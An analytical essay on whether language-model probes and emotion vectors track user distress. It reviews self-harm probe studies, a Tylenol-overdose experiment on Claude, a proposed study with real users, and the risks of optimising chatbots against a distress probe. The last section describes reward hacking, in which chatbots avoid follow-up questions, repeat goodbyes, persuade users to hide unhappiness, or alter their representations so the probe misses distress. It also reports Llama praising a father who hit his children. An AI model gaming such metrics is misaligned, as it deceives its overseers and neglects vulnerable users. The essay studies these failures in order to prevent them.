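Star and colleagues print a conversation in which the probe's estimate of distress is only loosely tied to the user's latest words. A 16-year-old boy says that his girlfriend is pregnant and that he is really stressing, and the probe estimates mild distress. In his next message he says that he wants to do his best as a husband and father, and the estimate rises to moderate or above.

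The probe may be responding to everything the user has said so far, or it may partly reflect the tone of the reply Llama is about to give, as Sofroniew and colleagues found for Claude's emotion vectors. If so, "estimated distress" partly measures how comforting the reply will be, and we would expect higher estimates to go with less teaching even if Llama had no representation of the user.

### Probes for self-harm

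*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) trains probes on four small open models to separate posts labelled as self-harm from control posts, using two collections of 400 and 600 posts. It reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen self-harm post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control post, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | First collection (AUC) | Second collection (AUC) |
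|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The collection mattered more than the model in most cases. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the gap to figurative language in the first collection and cleaner labels in the second.

On the first collection, the probes missed self-harm posts that used figurative language, referred to popular culture or had a legal or news context. They wrongly flagged posts by mental health advocates, posts that began with a content warning and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The wrongly flagged posts use the vocabulary of a crisis, but their writers give no sign of being distressed themselves. Such a probe could easily flag the man who worries about his brother by mistake.

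The label marks a type of sensitive content, so it doesn't measure the writer's distress either. A post about a court case can count as self-harm even if its writer is calm, and a probe that detected only distressed writers would be scored as wrong on that post.

The errors suggest that the probes respond largely to the topic and its usual vocabulary. To check this, researchers could train a classifier on word counts alone. If it reached the same AUC and made the same mistakes, the probes would be weak evidence that these models represent anything about the writer. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros report no such comparison. The best probes also read the last or second-to-last layer, where a model is close to choosing its next word, so they may partly detect words the model is about to produce.

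The study also compared the probes with averaged directions, built from self-harm and control posts in much the same way as emotion vectors. Gemma had the best probe on the first collection, but self-harm and control posts overlapped more along its averaged direction than along any other model's. The information seems to be spread over many dimensions in Gemma, so an averaged vector for distress could miss much of what a model represents about it, even if a trained probe can easily detect the information.

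### Feeling great after a dangerous dose

Both kinds of probe depend on labels that someone gave to texts. Sofroniew and colleagues instead changed one fact and kept the user's expressed feelings the same. The user says they feel really great, have just taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and no longer have any pain, then asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which could be fatal.

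The two messages differ by a single digit. In Claude's early layers, that digit had no clear effect on the emotion vectors. In the late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active in the dangerous version, even while the user was describing how good they felt. The difference was largest at the last token before the reply.

Both users express the same delight, so their expressed feelings can't explain this. The vector seems to respond to danger. This is surprising because the vectors built from stories usually resemble those for the current speaker's emotion, and the speaker here is a happy user. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vector reflects an assessment of the situation.

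Another of their transcripts fits this reading. A user combines technical terms nonsensically and complains of getting "blue values" instead of numbers. Activation of the "afraid" vector rises while Claude considers, in its written reasoning, whether the user is confused or having disorganised thoughts, although the user has not mentioned being afraid.

Two other explanations of the Tylenol result remain. The vector might reflect the alarm that a suitable reply would convey, if Claude begins preparing that reply while it processes the message. Or the vector might track the user's distress after all, if Claude represents the user as distressed even though they say they feel great. Someone who takes eight times the normal dose and asks for more could be suicidal and hiding it.

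A different kind of danger would help separate these possibilities. Suppose a user cheerfully mentions that the boiler flame has turned yellow and the whole family has become sleepy. These are signs of carbon monoxide poisoning, and nothing suggests that the user is secretly miserable. If "terrified" rose here too, hidden distress would be a poor explanation. Researchers could then ask Claude only to translate the message into French, so that the reply need not sound alarmed.

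### Which definitions remain

The table compares the results with the definitions of distress. In the table, "counts against" means something weaker than "rules out", because each result comes from particular models and texts.

| Representation | Definitions it counts against | What it may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Severity probe in Llama and Olmo | Distress as human readers rate it; danger without any expressed distress, if the rubric was the published one | The teacher's version of expressed distress, personal problems as a subject, or a plan to comfort |
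| Self-harm probes | The writer's feelings, expressed distress and the writer's own risk | The subject of self-harm and its vocabulary |
| "Terrified" in Claude | Expressed distress and the user's core affect, if the user is as happy as they say | Danger, the alarm in a suitable reply, or distress that Claude infers behind the cheerful words |

None of these studies tested distress as defined by a questionnaire score or a psychiatric criterion, because nobody questioned or examined the writers. They also studied different representations in different models. A single model could contain all three, and one might affect its tone while another affects whether it mentions an ambulance, so we shouldn't assume that a model has only one representation of distress.

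### A test with real users

Researchers can use invented messages to separate danger from expressed feeling, but they need real users to test whether a representation follows what a user feels. They would need at least three measurements for each conversation. Just before the model replies, the user would privately rate how upset they are at that moment. Several readers who see only the text would rate the distress it expresses. A clinician who hasn't seen the text would interview the user that day and judge whether their distress over the past two weeks is clinically significant.

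These measurements can disagree in every combination. The table shows the reading that each hypothesis predicts.

| User and message | Follows felt distress | Follows expressed distress | Follows clinical distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A depressed man writes that he can't bear this evening | High | High | High |
| A student who has failed an exam writes that she is in tears | High | High | Low |
| A depressed woman, miserable tonight, asks about train times | High | Low | High |
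| A man upset by a quarrel asks for help with a spreadsheet | High | Low | Low |
| A depressed woman, enjoying a good evening, describes last week's despair | Low | High | High |
| A calm customer claims to be at his wits' end to get a refund | Low | High | Low |
| A depressed man, enjoying a good evening, asks for a recipe | Low | Low | High |
| A contented woman asks for a recipe | Low | Low | Low |

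Real readings won't match one column perfectly, so researchers could estimate how much each measurement contributes:

$$R = a + b_F F + b_E E + b_C C + \text{error},$$

where $R$ is the reading and $F$, $E$ and $C$ are the felt, expressed and clinical ratings. If the representation follows expressed distress, $b_E$ should be large and the other two close to zero. A representation that followed more than one kind would have more than one large coefficient.

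The test needs many conversations because only those where felt and expressed distress differ are informative. If the two match in 90% of 1,000 conversations, only 100 conversations can distinguish them. Mismatches are probably more common than that, since readers' emotion labels matched writers' own labels poorly in the study by Li and colleagues.

No model could detect a user's misery from a message that only asks for train times. A useful test compares how well the model's reading and the readers' ratings predict the user's private rating. If the model's reading predicts it better, the model is using clues that readers miss, such as a gradual change in how the person writes. Sofroniew and colleagues also found a representation in Claude of characters who stay outwardly calm when the situation would normally make them angry, which may be relevant here.

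Unequal measurement error could bias the result. $E$ is precise because it averages ten readers' ratings, while $F$ is one person's quick rating. An effect of felt distress may then look like an effect of expressed distress. To reduce this bias, users could answer several questions instead of one, and two clinicians could rate each interview.

The researchers should also record danger separately, so that an elated user who plans to drive after two nights awake isn't grouped with contented users. A word-count classifier would show how well vocabulary alone predicts the readings.

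This design could also answer the objection about rubrics. Using half the users, researchers could train separate probes on the felt, expressed and clinical ratings. They could then check which probe best predicts the model's replies to the other half, and steer the model along each probe's direction. If only the expressed-distress direction made the replies gentler, that would be a good reason to call it the model's own representation of distress, without relying on one teacher's labels.

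Clinicians would have to contact anyone at serious risk immediately. Their help might change what that person writes later, so the analysis should use only messages from before the contact.

### An objective to reduce estimated distress

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to lower its users' distress, as estimated by a probe. The company wants people to feel better, but the training rewards a lower probe reading.

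Imagine 100 users, of whom 50 are distressed. Forty of them write openly about it and ten don't. The probe flags 90% of open messages and 10% of all others, so it flags

$$0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 60 = 42$$

users. Very different changes can bring this number down to 26.

| What happens | Users distressed | Users who write openly about it | Users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 40 | 42 |
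| Half of the distressed users recover | 25 | 20 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 |
| Half of those who wrote openly stop doing so | 50 | 20 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 |
| Raters reclassify many open messages as ordinary venting, and the retrained probe flags only half of them | 50 | 40 | 0.5 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 26 |

The company can't use the number of flagged users to tell these outcomes apart. The number would be the same if 25 distressed users left for another chatbot and 25 contented people replaced them. A change in users' emotional states also isn't always an improvement, because a user who went from misery into an elated manic episode would stop being flagged too.

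If the probe reads the activations of the chatbot that the company is training, training could also change how the chatbot represents an open message so that the probe no longer detects it, even if the users, their messages and the raters stay the same.

Training may favour the wrong change because it is easier to achieve. Say that a distressed user gets one of two replies. If the chatbot asks how long this has been going on, 60% of users say more about their distress in the next message. If it changes the subject, only 10% do. The chance that the probe flags the next message is

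$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

after the question and

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

after the change of subject. A chatbot trained on the next message's score would learn to change the subject, even if the question did more good over the following week.

### Evidence from trained systems

The closest evidence from a deployed chatbot concerns approval, not distress. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's replies users would mark with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to earn hearts, the prediction model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave them.

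They then used the predictions as part of the reward for training new versions of the chatbot. In a live test, the version with the strongest reward got 28% more hearts than one trained without it. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Han and colleagues also found that too much of this training produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often give a heart when they end a conversation happily, so a chatbot can earn more hearts by saying goodbye without being more helpful. The predictor had been accurate until the chatbot began to learn from it, and a distress probe could fail in the same way.

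Other researchers have trained chatbots directly on emotion scores, but with simulated users. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model plays the user and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply, and the final score is the reward. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a reward of +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the simulated user's next emotion is positive, neutral or negative. A higher reward shows that the chatbot has learned to change the simulator's score, but only a test with people could show whether the same replies help them.

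*Echo-N1* (2025) reports "severe reward hacking" in a chatbot trained for empathetic conversation with one type of reward model. The chatbot raised its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Training was stable with another type of reward, so the problem depends on the reward's design. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the reward to each stage of a conversation and warns that such a reward can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive. A persuasive chatbot could talk users out of saying they are unhappy.

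Estimates of distress may also depend on who rates the posts. In a random sample of posts from a fathers' forum, Aquilina and colleagues found that the odds of seeing distress were about seven times as high for fathers as for other readers. The fathers also knew which forum the posts came from, so being fathers may not fully explain the difference. Still, a company could lower its estimate substantially by replacing fathers with other raters, without helping anyone. Instructions can also change models' estimates. When the researchers told models which community a post came from and gave them examples, the models overestimated distress less often. But on posts from a women's forum, the share they rated too low rose from 8% to 17%.

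Making the user actually feel better may still be the wrong goal. In another conversation from Star and colleagues, a father admits to slapping his children. Llama first tells him that this is physical abuse and never acceptable. When he says he has mostly kept his temper, it praises his courage and self-control. Nobody had trained Llama to lower the probe's estimate, but such training would favour praise if praise calmed the father more than the warning did, because the objective doesn't include the children's safety.

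A company could detect some of these failures with a measure it doesn't use in training, such as private ratings collected from users a week later, including users who had stopped using the chatbot. In the example with 100 users, those ratings would improve only if the distressed users had recovered. The company still wouldn't learn from them what had happened to the father's children.
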